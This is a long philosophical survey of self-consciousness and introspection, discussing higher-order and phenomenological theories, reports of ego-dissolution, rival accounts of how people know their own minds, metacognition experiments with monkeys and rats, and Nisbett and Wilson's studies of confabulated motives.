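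The premise about recognition is also open to doubt, because someone who feels a pain does not have to work out whose it is. Perry's explanation is that some ways of getting information can only give people information about themselves. If feeling pain is one of them, a woman can think "I am in pain" without first being aware of herself. Zahavi objects that without for-me-ness her own mind would either be hidden from her or appear to her just as other minds do. But she could find out about her own mind in a different way than she finds out about other minds, even if her experiences contain no awareness of herself.

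Fred Dretske and Michael Tye objected that the higher-order theory rules out conscious experience in infants and animals. To think "I am in pain", a creature presumably needs some concept of pain and of itself. Peter Carruthers, who defends a related theory, accepts that creatures have phenomenal feelings only if they can conceptualise their own mental states, and he denies that young children are self-conscious. It seems implausible that young children therefore feel nothing, since it is more certain that a crying newborn feels something than that any premise of the theory is true. Newborns do seem to have a primitive sense of their own bodies, but sensing where one's legs are is not the same as representing oneself as being in pain.

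Ned Block and others have raised a further difficulty about higher-order thoughts that have no object. Suppose a woman has the unconscious thought "I am in pain" when she is not in pain. If this feels to her like pain, the feeling does not depend on any pain becoming conscious, and it is hard to say which of her states is the conscious one. If it feels like nothing, having the thought is not enough to produce a feeling. Defenders of higher-order theories can accept the first alternative and say that consciousness is a matter of how one's own mind seems to one. This is consistent but gives up the attractive idea that a thought makes an *existing* pain conscious. Kriegel's theory avoids empty cases because a state must exist to represent itself.

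Tim Bayne also raises the objection about infants and animals against Kant. If unified experience requires a concept of oneself, then infants and most animals lack unified experience, which is hard to believe of a dog that sees and smells its dinner. A Kantian might require less, such as awareness of one's own body. But Anscombe's imaginary person in the sensory deprivation tank has no bodily sensations and still seems to have a unified mind. The Kantian therefore needs a form of self-awareness that both a baby and the person in the tank could have. Pre-reflective self-awareness might qualify, but then Kant's argument would need support from Zahavi's.

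Susan Hurley objects to the claim that the concertgoer's experiences are unified because she ascribes them all to herself. Her thought "I am hearing and seeing all this" is, in Hurley's phrase, "just more contents" of her mind. Something must unify it with the sound and the sight, and a further thought about herself would need unifying in turn. This objection seems decisive against the idea that self-ascription creates unity, but it does not affect the weaker claim that anyone who has unified experience must be capable of ascribing it to herself.

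### Inserted thoughts

Some people with schizophrenia report that other people's thoughts, or even the thoughts of objects, enter their minds. Psychiatrists call this thought insertion. At face value, these people are conscious of a thought without being aware of it as their own.

The usual reply distinguishes a sense of agency, the feeling of producing a thought, from a sense of ownership, the feeling that the thought is one's own. On this account, the patient has lost only the sense of agency. She still experiences the thought as hers because it occurs in her mind, but she feels that someone else produced it, much as a person whose arm is pushed feels that someone else moved it.

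The reply may misrepresent what patients say, since some deny that the thoughts are theirs, not just that they produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third possibility, that these patients retain only a sense of *location*, meaning that they find the thought within their own mind. If so, people can be conscious of a thought without experiencing it as their own in any stronger sense.

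This would refute the view that all experience comes with a feeling of ownership, but Zahavi claims less. The patient has first-personal access to the thought, which is why it disturbs her, and this may be all that for-me-ness requires. The case is harder for a higher-order theorist to explain, because on that theory the patient must represent herself as thinking the very thought that she sincerely says she is not thinking. She could do so unconsciously while consciously denying it, but there is no independent reason to believe that she does.

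### Reports of losing the self

Some people report losing the self during meditation or after taking psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research and concludes that "self-loss" covers several different experiences. Some people stop thinking about themselves or lose access to facts about their lives. One described forgetting that he was "a male, a human, a being on Earth". Others no longer feel that their body is theirs, stop feeling it altogether, or have no sense of being anywhere.

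Users of 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic found in the toxin of a toad, report especially dramatic effects. In an online survey of 515 users, 88 per cent said they had lost their usual awareness of where they were, and 97 per cent said they had lost their usual sense of time.

The studies of meditators are much smaller. One followed a single man with about 20,000 hours of practice, who could reportedly make his sense of location and of owning his body fade at will. When they did, only a faint background sense of his body remained, and he could not tell which hand was his left. In another study, researchers recorded the brain activity of 12 long-term meditators as they tried to enter a selfless state. One of them said afterwards, "There was an experience but it had no address."

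The participants in that second study knew what the researchers were looking for, because their instructions described an experience free of any sense of agency or ownership. Millière and colleagues doubt that such reports are widespread confabulation, partly because people in very different settings say similar things. That agreement is weaker evidence in the case of meditators, many of whom trained in Buddhist traditions that teach that the self is an illusion. The measures used in drug studies have a different weakness. Several brain-imaging studies relied on a single statement about the "disintegration" of the self or ego, and a high score on it does not show what the person lost.

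Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, tried to measure such experiences in more detail. They studied "pure awareness", a state in which meditators say they are aware of awareness itself. Their online survey drew 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. Each person chose one remembered experience and answered 92 questions about it on a slider from 0 to 100, including "Was there a sense of self?" Gamma and Metzinger then looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. They settled on 12 groups and named one "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness".

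They use "non-egoic self-awareness" to mean that awareness is aware of itself without any first-person perspective. This is close to Sartre's description of consciousness without an ego, and if it occurs, it is a kind of *self*-awareness in which nobody is aware of herself. But the survey cannot show that it occurs, because the 12 groups are based on which descriptions people give together, not on whether those descriptions are accurate. The groups captured 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. The sample was also far from random. Metzinger emailed committed meditators and asked them to pass the survey on before he advertised it more widely. In the final sample, 44 per cent practised Vipassana, a Buddhist technique, and 35 per cent practised Zen.

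In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi (2026) argue that even the most extreme reports of drug experiences do not describe a total loss of self-consciousness. They analysed 411 written accounts of taking 5-MeO-DMT, nearly all from the website Erowid. Of these, 223 described some loss or disruption of self-consciousness, and 69 described an extreme form. In 53 accounts, people described *more* self-consciousness than usual, and one felt like someone "swimming in an ocean of myself".

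Their best point is about what people mean by words like "ego". The philosophers Chris Letheby and Raphaël Millière both cited the writer Michael Pollan, who took 5-MeO-DMT and described a thought with "no longer a thinker to have it". Elsewhere in his account, Pollan describes the ego as "that inner neurotic who insists on running the mental show". He may therefore have lost his sense of being Michael Pollan, with his ambitions and worries, without losing all first-personal awareness.

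Day and Zahavi also argue that Pollan's terror must have mattered to *someone*, so he must have kept some self-awareness. This is less convincing, because if DeGrazia is right about the newborn, her pain matters to her even though she is not aware that she is the one in pain. Pollan's terror could have been like that. They also hold as a matter of principle that every conscious state has for-me-ness. No report could then count against this claim, but the 69 extreme cases do not support it either. Day sorted the accounts and Zahavi, who has defended the principle for decades, checked the sorting. They call their analysis exploratory and recommend interviews, in which researchers could ask people what they meant.

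Some of this dispute is verbal. Millière now accepts that all conscious states have for-me-ness, but would rather not call it self-consciousness. Letheby's disagreement is more substantial. He grants that Pollan is better placed than anyone else to report on his own experience, but denies that this is because the experience *presented* itself to Pollan in a special way.

All these reports depend on memory. If Pollan was not aware of himself during the experience, how can he remember it as something that happened to him? One answer is that the "I" comes from remembering the experience. If people can remember only their own experiences, someone who remembers an experience of terror can correctly conclude "I was terrified", whether or not the terror included any awareness of himself. Some philosophers have argued that nobody could remember a state with no content at all, but terror and bliss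 have content.

Memory is equally weak evidence that self-awareness was absent. Many people in Day and Zahavi's sample said that they could not properly describe or even remember what had happened, and the drug may have stopped them from forming a memory of whatever self-awareness they had. The most extreme cases are blackouts, which, as *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* points out, may not be experiences at all. Looking back, a person may be unable to tell whether she lacked self-awareness or has forgotten it. The reports are fairly good evidence that experience can continue without a life story, a sense of owning one's body or a sense of place, but they do not show whether anything as thin as for-me-ness can also disappear.

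### What reflection adds

For phenomenologists, reflection makes explicit an awareness that people already have. The woman listening to music can turn her attention to her own hearing, describe it and ask whether she is enjoying the piece. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that reflection changes the experience and always lags slightly behind it, because she can only attend to something she has already begun to hear. Reflection also lets her examine her beliefs and desires, which Edmund Husserl thought people must do to criticise and change them. On this view, a newborn's pain would already have its first-personal character before she could reflect on it, and learning to think "I am in pain" would later add a thought about the pain.

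Self-representation has a larger role in Rosenthal's theory, since without it the newborn's pain would not feel like anything. But the representation that makes a pain conscious is unconscious. A person begins to reflect when a further thought makes that representation conscious too, so that she is aware of her awareness of the pain. Rosenthal can therefore say that all consciousness involves representing oneself while allowing that many conscious creatures never reflect.

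A Kantian would say that reflection uses a capacity that any subject of unified experience must have. When the concertgoer thinks "I hear that violin as flat", she distinguishes how the violin sounds to her from how it is, and may wonder whether it sounds flat because of where she is sitting. She adds the idea that her experience is one point of view on a world that does not depend on it.

For someone who rejects all three arguments, reflection adds self-consciousness itself, at least of the introspective kind.

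None of these theories implies that people automatically know their own motives. The man who was defensive throughout a meeting may have been irritated the whole time, and every moment of that irritation may have had for-me-ness, but he still had to work out that it was why he kept interrupting.

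## How introspection works

A man who notices that he keeps interrupting people in a meeting can infer that he is irritated, and so can his colleagues. Most people assume that he also has a way of finding out that his colleagues lack. Philosophers call it introspection, but they disagree about how it works, and some doubt that it gives people any access to states like belief. How it works affects how much people can expect to know about themselves, because a way of finding out about one's pains may not help with one's motives.

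### What counts as introspection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept. First, introspection produces judgments about mental states, so someone is introspecting if she judges that her arms *feel* crossed, but not if she judges that they are crossed. Second, it is a way of learning only about one's own mind. A woman who sees in a mirror that she looks angry is not introspecting, because she could use the same method on her sister. Third, it concerns what is in one's mind now or was there a moment ago. Philosophers generally don't use the word for asking oneself why one ended a relationship last month, though people do in everyday speech.

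Many philosophers add further conditions, which are more controversial. Some say introspection must be direct, without reasoning from facts about the outside world. Some say it must detect a state that already existed. This would rule out silently saying to oneself "I am now saying 'applesauce' to myself", which is true only because one says it. Others say introspection requires effort, since people do not seem to introspect all day. Anyone who thinks the mind constantly monitors itself will reject this condition.

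None of these conditions requires introspection to be accurate. A judgment about one's own mind is *infallible* if one cannot make it and be wrong, and *incorrigible* if nobody else could show that it was wrong. A state is *self-intimating* if nobody can be in it without knowing it. Descartes and many later philosophers thought that some judgments about one's own mind were infallible. Crispin Wright compares a person who knows her own mind to someone looking into a kaleidoscope. Nobody else can see the colours inside, so the viewer is the one to ask about them, but she might be colour-blind and not know it. Wright thinks that self-knowledge is more secure than this, but the comparison shows that someone can have privileged access and still make mistakes.

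Some judgments about oneself are trivially infallible because making them makes them true. Judging "I am thinking of a banana", for example, involves thinking of a banana. But a calm person can judge "I am angry", so that judgment can be wrong.

The four most discussed accounts of introspection are easiest to compare on the same two questions. Suppose Maya asks herself whether she believes it will rain this afternoon, and then whether she is angry with a friend who has just cancelled dinner.

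### Scanning one's own mind

David Armstrong thought that people perceive their own mental states through an inner sense, and in 1968 he described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". If Maya asks herself whether she believes it will rain, then on Armstrong's account she already has a belief about the rain. The scanning process detects that belief and causes a second one, that she believes it will rain. If she is angry, the process detects her anger in the same way. The state and her awareness of it are separate, so she can be angry without being aware of it, or believe she is angry when she is not.

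In 2003 Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism that could explain how people know their own beliefs and desires. They picture a person's beliefs as sentences in a box. When Maya introspects on her belief that it will rain, the mechanism copies "it will rain" from the box, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and puts the result back in the box. For her desires, it copies from a different box, adds "I desire that", and puts the result in the belief box.

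Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich don't explain how the mechanism tells a belief from a desire. A state is a belief largely because of what it causes a person to do, and a mechanism that only reads the sentence could not detect that. The sentence also wouldn't show how *confident* Maya is about the rain. Goldman suggests that people recognise the type of state they are in much as they recognise types of objects they see, and copy only the state's content. This account works better for anger, which usually has a distinctive feel, than for the belief that it will rain, which doesn't seem to.

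If the scanning process is separate from the mind's other abilities, damage should sometimes destroy one and spare the other. Nichols and Stich argue that people with schizophrenia can reason well about minds but monitor their own badly, while autistic people monitor their own minds well but struggle to reason about other people's. Both claims are controversial, and Carruthers disputes them at length in *How we know our own minds* (2009).

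### Looking at the sky

Gareth Evans thought that people often learn what they believe without looking inward. If someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would answer this question about his own mind by thinking about international politics. Similarly, someone who looks at the clouds and concludes that it will rain can say that she believes it will.

Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if something is the case, believe that you believe it. Maya can follow the rule only if she has concluded that it will rain, and anyone who has concluded that believes it. The rule therefore gives her a true answer about herself even if it doesn't rain, and even though clouds are not evidence about anybody's mind, which makes it look like a bad rule.

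This explains well how people usually answer questions about their beliefs, but Maya may learn what she thinks now, after looking at the sky, and not what she thought before she asked. The explanation also seems to fail for beliefs people hold against the evidence. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, mentions a groundless conviction that the Lions will win the Super Bowl. A fan who considered the team's record might conclude they had no chance and say he didn't believe they would win, while remaining convinced that they would.

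Anger is harder still, because Maya may not find out whether she is angry by asking the obvious outward question, whether her friend treated her badly. She may decide that the friend had an excellent excuse and be angry anyway, or that the friend behaved terribly and not care. Robert Gordon argues that the outward method works for all attitudes. On his view, someone finds out which ice cream she wants by thinking about the flavours and then expressing the attitude that results. Perhaps Maya could think about the cancelled dinner and see what she feels like saying, but she would then be relying on her reaction to the facts as well as the facts themselves.

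Gilbert Harman made a similar claim about perception. He predicted that when people look at a tree and try to attend to their experience of it, they will find only features of the tree. Ned Block and others replied that people can attend to blurriness, or to the spots of light they see when they press on their eyes, neither of which seems to be a feature of anything in front of them.

### Shoemaker and self-blindness

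According to Sydney Shoemaker, a rational person who has a belief and the concept of belief already knows that she has that belief, so Maya doesn't need to detect her belief about the rain. If the belief is available to her for reasoning and action, she is disposed to take an umbrella, to say "I believe it will rain" when someone asks, and to plan her afternoon around it. Shoemaker thinks that believing that one believes something consists in having such dispositions. Philosophers call this a constitutive account because, on this view, knowing about the belief is part of having it. Matthew Boyle goes further and holds that the belief and the awareness of it are a single state.

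Anger is again the harder case, because people are sometimes angry without realising it. Shoemaker might say that Maya's anger is self-intimating only when it is available to her in the way her belief about the rain is. This is plausible, but it makes the claim almost trivial, because "available" comes close to meaning "known".

Shoemaker's best-known argument for his view concerns an imaginary condition he calls self-blindness. A self-blind person is as intelligent and rational as anyone else and has concepts such as belief and pain, but can find out about his own mental states only as others do, for instance by watching what he does. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, set out the argument, which concerns a man called George:

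1. If people know their beliefs through an inner sense, someone could lose that sense and keep his intelligence, rationality and concepts. He would be self-blind.
2. Suppose George is self-blind. Since he is rational, he will see that there is something wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", and will avoid saying such things.
3. He will also see that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
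4. So nothing George says or does will distinguish him from someone with ordinary self-knowledge.
5. In that case he has ordinary self-knowledge and is not self-blind after all.
6. So self-blindness is impossible, and people do not know their beliefs through an inner sense.

Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but rejects the first premise. Shoemaker defends that premise by comparing beliefs to trees and mountains, which could exist even if nobody could perceive them. Parrott points out that beliefs, unlike mountains, are states of a person. Something else about rational people might guarantee that they have access to their beliefs, even if a belief and the awareness of it are separate states.

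He thinks that rationality guarantees this. Someone might notice that he keeps checking his locks and glancing over his shoulder, and conclude that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. His behaviour is good evidence that he has the belief, but not that the neighbourhood is unsafe. If he knew about all his beliefs in this way, he would have to treat them as facts about himself that might have nothing to do with his reasons. A rational person can't see all his beliefs like that, so he needs some other access to them. This explanation seems at least as good as Shoemaker's, and it fits better with the fact that people are sometimes wrong about what they believe.

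The second premise faces a problem when George's evidence about the weather conflicts with his evidence about himself. Byrne and Paul imagine that the cat has come in soaking wet and rain is forecast. But George is walking out without an umbrella, carrying papers that the rain would ruin. He seems to have good evidence both that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it is. This would puzzle him, and his puzzlement would reveal that he is self-blind.

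Shoemaker replies that George must also consider what evidence he has about the weather. A man who knows about the wet cat and the forecast probably believes that it is raining, and may just have mislaid his umbrella. But Byrne and Paul answer that George has this evidence only if he *believes* that the cat came in wet. To take into account that he has it, he would have to know one of his own beliefs, and the dispute is about whether he can.

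The step from George's behaviour to his self-knowledge is also doubtful. Byrne and Paul object that Shoemaker may only have described a good way of faking self-knowledge. Parrott defends Shoemaker, arguing that George is not pretending, because he reasons from what he takes to be true and so ascribes the right beliefs to himself. But Amy Kind argues in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox* (2003) that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness, and that George might have the first without the second.

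Even if George knows what he believes, it doesn't follow that *other* people have no inner sense. Byrne and Paul compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green" so successfully that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Their success doesn't show that nobody has normal colour vision. Similarly, George's reasoning might be a backup that ordinary people rarely need.

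Shoemaker has another argument that does not depend on George's behaviour. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), he argues that rational people revise their attitudes to keep them consistent and need to know their attitudes to do this, so nobody could be both rational and self-blind. The obvious objection is that the revision could happen automatically. Shoemaker can reply that some ways of resolving an inconsistency, such as running another experiment, make sense only for someone who knows what she believes.

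These arguments show that a rational person could know many of her beliefs without an inner sense, though they do not refute the claim that we have one. They also support Evans at least as much as Shoemaker, because George finds out whether he believes that it is raining by considering whether it is. He would have much more trouble answering "Are you angry?", because no question about the world outside him always has the same answer as that one.

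### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers argues that people learn what they believe by using the same ability they use to understand others. He thinks they can introspect their perceptions, mental images and inner speech, but can know their beliefs, desires and intentions only by interpreting what they introspect, along with their behaviour and circumstances.

If Maya wonders whether she believes it will rain, she may hear the words "better take an umbrella" in her head, picture a wet street, or notice that she has shut the windows. From such cues, her mind infers that she believes it will rain. To tell whether she is angry with a friend, she relies on the heat in her face, the speech to the friend she is silently rehearsing, and the friend's last-minute cancellation. These inferences are fast and unconscious, so it seems to her that she just knows. Alison Gopnik had earlier compared this impression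 to that of an expert chess player, who feels that they simply see that a move is strong.

Carruthers thinks that people know more about themselves than an observer would, because they have more evidence. For example, only they can hear their own inner speech. But they interpret this evidence in the same way an observer would, and they can misinterpret it.

Carruthers's main evidence is that people confabulate. In one famous experiment, the position of pairs of stockings on a table influenced which pair shoppers chose, but the shoppers gave other reasons for their choice. Most psychologists conclude that the shoppers did not know what caused their choice. Carruthers thinks they were also wrong about their attitudes. A shopper who says "I thought this pair was the softest" may never have thought so. She attributes the judgment to herself because it would make sense of what she did, and it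 seems to her that she is remembering it.

This is good evidence that people sometimes interpret themselves without noticing, but weaker evidence that they always do. Nichols and Stich agree that people often work out their attitudes by inference, and claim only that a monitoring mechanism operates as well. Some people report definite thoughts with no words or images in them. Carruthers would have to say that these people are interpreting something else or are mistaken about their own experience.

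The four accounts are compatible. Maya could know about her anger through an inner sense, know what she believes about the weather through Evans's method, and work out by interpretation that she resents her friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as implausible that any one account covers all self-knowledge, which seems right. If so, the disagreement is about which method people use for which mental states, and it matters most for motives.

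### Access to motives

Suppose a man in a meeting feels hot and tense. He believes his colleague's plan is too expensive, but he keeps interrupting because he is irritated, not because of the cost. He could know about the tension, the belief and the irritation and still be wrong about his motive, because his motive is whatever actually moved him to act.

An inner sense might detect the irritation and the tension, and perhaps the belief, without detecting which of them caused an action. To detect that, he would need a further process that tracked causes, and Armstrong's account gives no reason to expect a reliable one.

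Evans's method works well for the belief, since the man can find out whether he thinks the plan is too expensive by thinking about the plan. But it is likely to mislead him about why he interrupted. He will look for reasons to interrupt and find a good one, that the plan is too expensive, even though that wasn't why he did it. If people learn about their motives by looking outward, we would expect them to make this kind of flattering mistake all the time.

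On Shoemaker's account, the man knows what he believes because he is rational and the belief is available to him. But the account does not guarantee that he knows his motive, because causing an interruption is not part of what it is to be a belief or a feeling. Akeel Bilgrami is one of the few philosophers who argue that people have a special authority about their own motives. He argues that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the beliefs and desires that make sense of it, and since they are sometimes responsible, they must sometimes have this knowledge. This argument does not show how often they have it. People also blame those who acted from spite without realising it.

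Carruthers's theory has the most pessimistic implications for self-knowledge. It implies that the man can introspect the tension but has to interpret himself even to find out what he believes, and that his explanation of the interruptions is a further interpretation. He has some evidence that his colleagues lack, such as what he was muttering to himself, but they may be less reluctant to conclude that he was being petty.

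On all four accounts, therefore, knowledge of motives is less secure than knowledge of sensations, though for different reasons. On most of them, people's explanations of their own conduct do not come from introspection in the philosopher's sense, so poor explanations would not show that people are bad at introspection.

### Mistakes about current experience

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often make mistakes even about their current experience. One of his examples is peripheral vision. Most people think they see a large part of the scene in front of them clearly. Schwitzgebel, like Daniel Dennett and Susan Blackmore, claims that people experience clarity only in a small region, one or two degrees across, which moves rapidly as their eyes move. Dennett suggested a test with a playing card. Someone who looks straight ahead and holds the card at the edge of her vision can't tell whether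 it is red or black.

Schwitzgebel also points out that people disagree about basic features of their own experience. Some claim to feel their shoes on their feet all day, while others say they feel them only when they think about them. Some philosophers report a distinctive experience of thinking, beyond any images or emotions, and others find no such experience. Early psychologists took introspection very seriously. Wilhelm Wundt reportedly ignored reports from anyone with fewer than 50,000 trials of practice, and Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. Yet their laboratories never agreed on whether thought without images was possible.

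One reply is that people may disagree about their experiences because those experiences differ. Jakob Hohwy has defended this view. It is plausible for some disputes, such as those about how vivid mental images are. It is less plausible that trained observers in one laboratory had thoughts without images while those in another did not.

A second reply is that errors about peripheral vision may show only that people generalise badly. When someone wonders whether part of the scene looks clear, she tends to look at it, and then it does look clear. She could be right about each part and still be wrong to conclude that the whole scene looks clear at once. Schwitzgebel can answer that people who keep their eyes still are often surprised by how little they see clearly, so they did not know what their experience was like a moment earlier.

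The most convincing reply is that researchers have checked some reports against behaviour and found them accurate. In a 1978 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judged whether pairs of letters, such as M and O, were in alphabetical order, and then said how they had done it. Some said they had run through the letters in between, and the longer the sequence they reported, the longer they had taken to answer. When people said they had known the answer automatically, they had answered quickly however far apart the letters were.

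Psychologists have also long agreed about how similar two colours can be before people stop noticing a difference. So Schwitzgebel is probably right that people are unreliable about the general structure of their experience, but he has not shown that they are often wrong about whether they are in pain. He doubts that introspection is a single faculty whose accuracy one could measure. He compares it to taking in a poster at a conference, which people do with whatever abilities help.

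### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals cannot describe their experience, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines introspection as the ability to *express* the results of monitoring one's own mind, which an animal could do without words. David Smith's monkeys may have been doing this when they passed on difficult trials. Smith and his colleagues had already tested a bottlenosed dolphin in 1995. It had to distinguish a high tone from slightly lower ones, and it could give a third response when it was unsure. The dolphin used this response mostly for tones hard to tell apart, and it slowed and wavered as it swam towards the response paddles.

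Rats can do something similar. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal trained rats to classify a noise as short or long. Before answering, a rat could decline the test for a small but certain reward. The rats declined more often when the noise was of medium length, and they did worst on these noises when they had to answer.

Carruthers thinks such results do not require an animal to ascribe any state to itself. When a pattern is hard to classify, one of Smith's monkeys is drawn about equally to both answers, and it expects each to sometimes bring a pellet and sometimes a delay. Passing never brings a delay, so the monkey passes. The monkey is uncertain, but its expectations are only about the screen and the food. Carruthers adds that animals probably have a mechanism that holds them back when two actions attract them equally, which would explain why the dolphin wavered.

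Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used a design that makes this explanation harder to apply. Each monkey saw a picture, which then disappeared. After a delay, the monkey could usually either take a memory test, in which it had to pick out the picture from a set of four, or decline. On about a third of trials, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts. Crucially, the monkeys decided whether to take the test before the four pictures appeared, so they did not yet have competing answers to choose between.

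Both of Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on the tests they had to take. Their scores would have been the same if they had declined tests at random or out of laziness. They also declined more often after long delays, when their memories had faded. The monkeys might have just learned to decline after a long delay, so Hampton also ran trials with a normal delay but no picture at the start. They usually declined on these trials, where they had nothing to remember.

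Later experiments addressed the worry that monkeys learn which situations to avoid. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested whether monkeys would still decline appropriately when the task changed. Six monkeys had to remember where food was hidden among four places, and across several versions of the task they continued to decline when their memory was weak. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), monkeys saw a series of images and then had to put two of them in order. They were less accurate and declined more often when few images had come between the two. No image was difficult in itself, so they could not have learned to avoid a particular one. But they could not tell how hard a test was until they saw the pair, so Carruthers's explanation might still apply to this result.

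Monkeys can also judge an answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, describes how Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace let monkeys bet on their answers to a memory test. After picking a picture as its answer, a monkey chose a symbol to place its bet. One symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while another always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often when they had been right.

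The evidence for rats is weaker. Computer models later reproduced Foote and Crystal's results with simulated animals that had only learned which response earned the most reward after each sound. In 2017 another group reported that rats which had learned to decline memory tests for smells still did so when the test changed. This result is closer to the evidence from monkeys, but there is much less evidence of this kind from rats.

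The experiments with monkeys strongly suggest that some animals respond to the state of their own memory. Hampton (2019) concludes that some of this behaviour seems to rest on introspection of private mental states. The signal is private, since an observer watching the screen could not tell what the monkey remembered. But Carruthers can reply that a strong memory simply makes the monkey expect a peanut, while a weak one does not. The memory would then affect the monkey's choice without the monkey representing it *as* a memory, so the process would not meet the condition that introspection produce judgments about mental states. An opt-out test is unlikely to settle this, because a monkey would make the same choice whether it thought "I remember the picture" or "this test will get me a peanut".

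## How well people know their own motives

Suppose someone asks the man from the meeting why he kept interrupting, and he says that his colleague's plan was too expensive. His real motive may have been irritation. To check his answer, a researcher needs to estimate his motive without relying on what he says. She can change something about a situation and see whether people act differently, or she can study a long series of one person's choices and infer what that person cared about. Psychologists using the first method mostly concluded that people know little about why they act, but those using the second have recently found that people know a good deal.

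Even if the man's answer is correct, he may have worked it out the same way a colleague who watched the meeting could have. His reports show privileged access to his motives only if they are more accurate than an observer's guesses.

### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed this standard in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and argued that people usually fail to meet it. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) describes their article as perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness.

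In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs. Some of them learned the pair "ocean" and "moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. On average, the eight pairs of this kind doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs. But when the experimenters asked why they had said "Tide", they almost never mentioned the pair, and said instead that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

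The stocking experiment took place in a shop, where 52 passers-by thought they were answering a consumer survey. They examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought the interviewer was mad. In a larger study, 378 people judged four nightgowns that did differ, and they also favoured the right-hand end.

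In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students denied that disliking the teacher had affected how they judged his accent. They said that his accent had made them like him less, when their dislike of him had made them judge his accent more harshly.

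Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain what they did by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they came to do it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only be saying why people in general enjoy parties, after checking that none of his enemies came. The theory predicts that people will be right when the real cause is plausible, and that they will be no more accurate than an observer who knows only the outline of the situation.

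Nisbett tested both predictions in an experiment with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent grades, and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how much each detail had influenced each judgment. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how details like these would affect someone's judgment.

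For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects of the details, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, but the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgments, the readers' correlations were between -0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. The readers and observers agreed closely on all four judgments. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the readers showed no privileged access, even for intelligence, where their reports were almost perfectly accurate.

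### What group averages can hide

Each reader saw only one version of the file, so Nisbett and Bellows never measured how the spilled coffee affected any individual reader. They compared the average judgments of people who had read about the coffee with those of people who had not. If the spill made some readers like the applicant more and others like her less, the average effect could be zero even if every reader correctly reported how it had affected them. Each correlation was also based on only five details. Critics who reanalysed the data objected to the statistical tests and concluded that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them.

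The same problem affects the word-pair experiment. Suppose 100 students learn the pair "ocean" and "moon", and 20 of them later say "Tide". About ten would have said it anyway, so even if all 20 knew their own minds perfectly, about ten would correctly deny that the pair had influenced them. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson took each target word and divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the pair had probably influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some words, far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced, while for others nobody reported one. This is hard to reconcile with students having good access to the influence of the pairs, but it doesn't show which individual students were wrong.

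A further objection is that some of the questions were about causes that nobody could have observed. The shopper saw the stockings in only one order. To know that their position mattered, she would have to know what she would have chosen in a different order, and she could not learn that by introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reappraisal of the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. Perhaps the last pair she handled really did seem softest to her, and she chose it for that reason. She would be wrong about the stockings, which were identical, and unaware of why they seemed different, but right about her motive. Carruthers thinks she may never have judged them softest, but the experiment does not show that.

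This defence works less well for the students who disliked the teacher. Besides failing to mention a cause they had no way of observing, they cited his accent as a reason for disliking him, when in fact their dislike made the accent irritating. The man in the meeting may be making the same mistake if he blames his irritation on a bad plan, when the plan seems bad to him because he is irritated.

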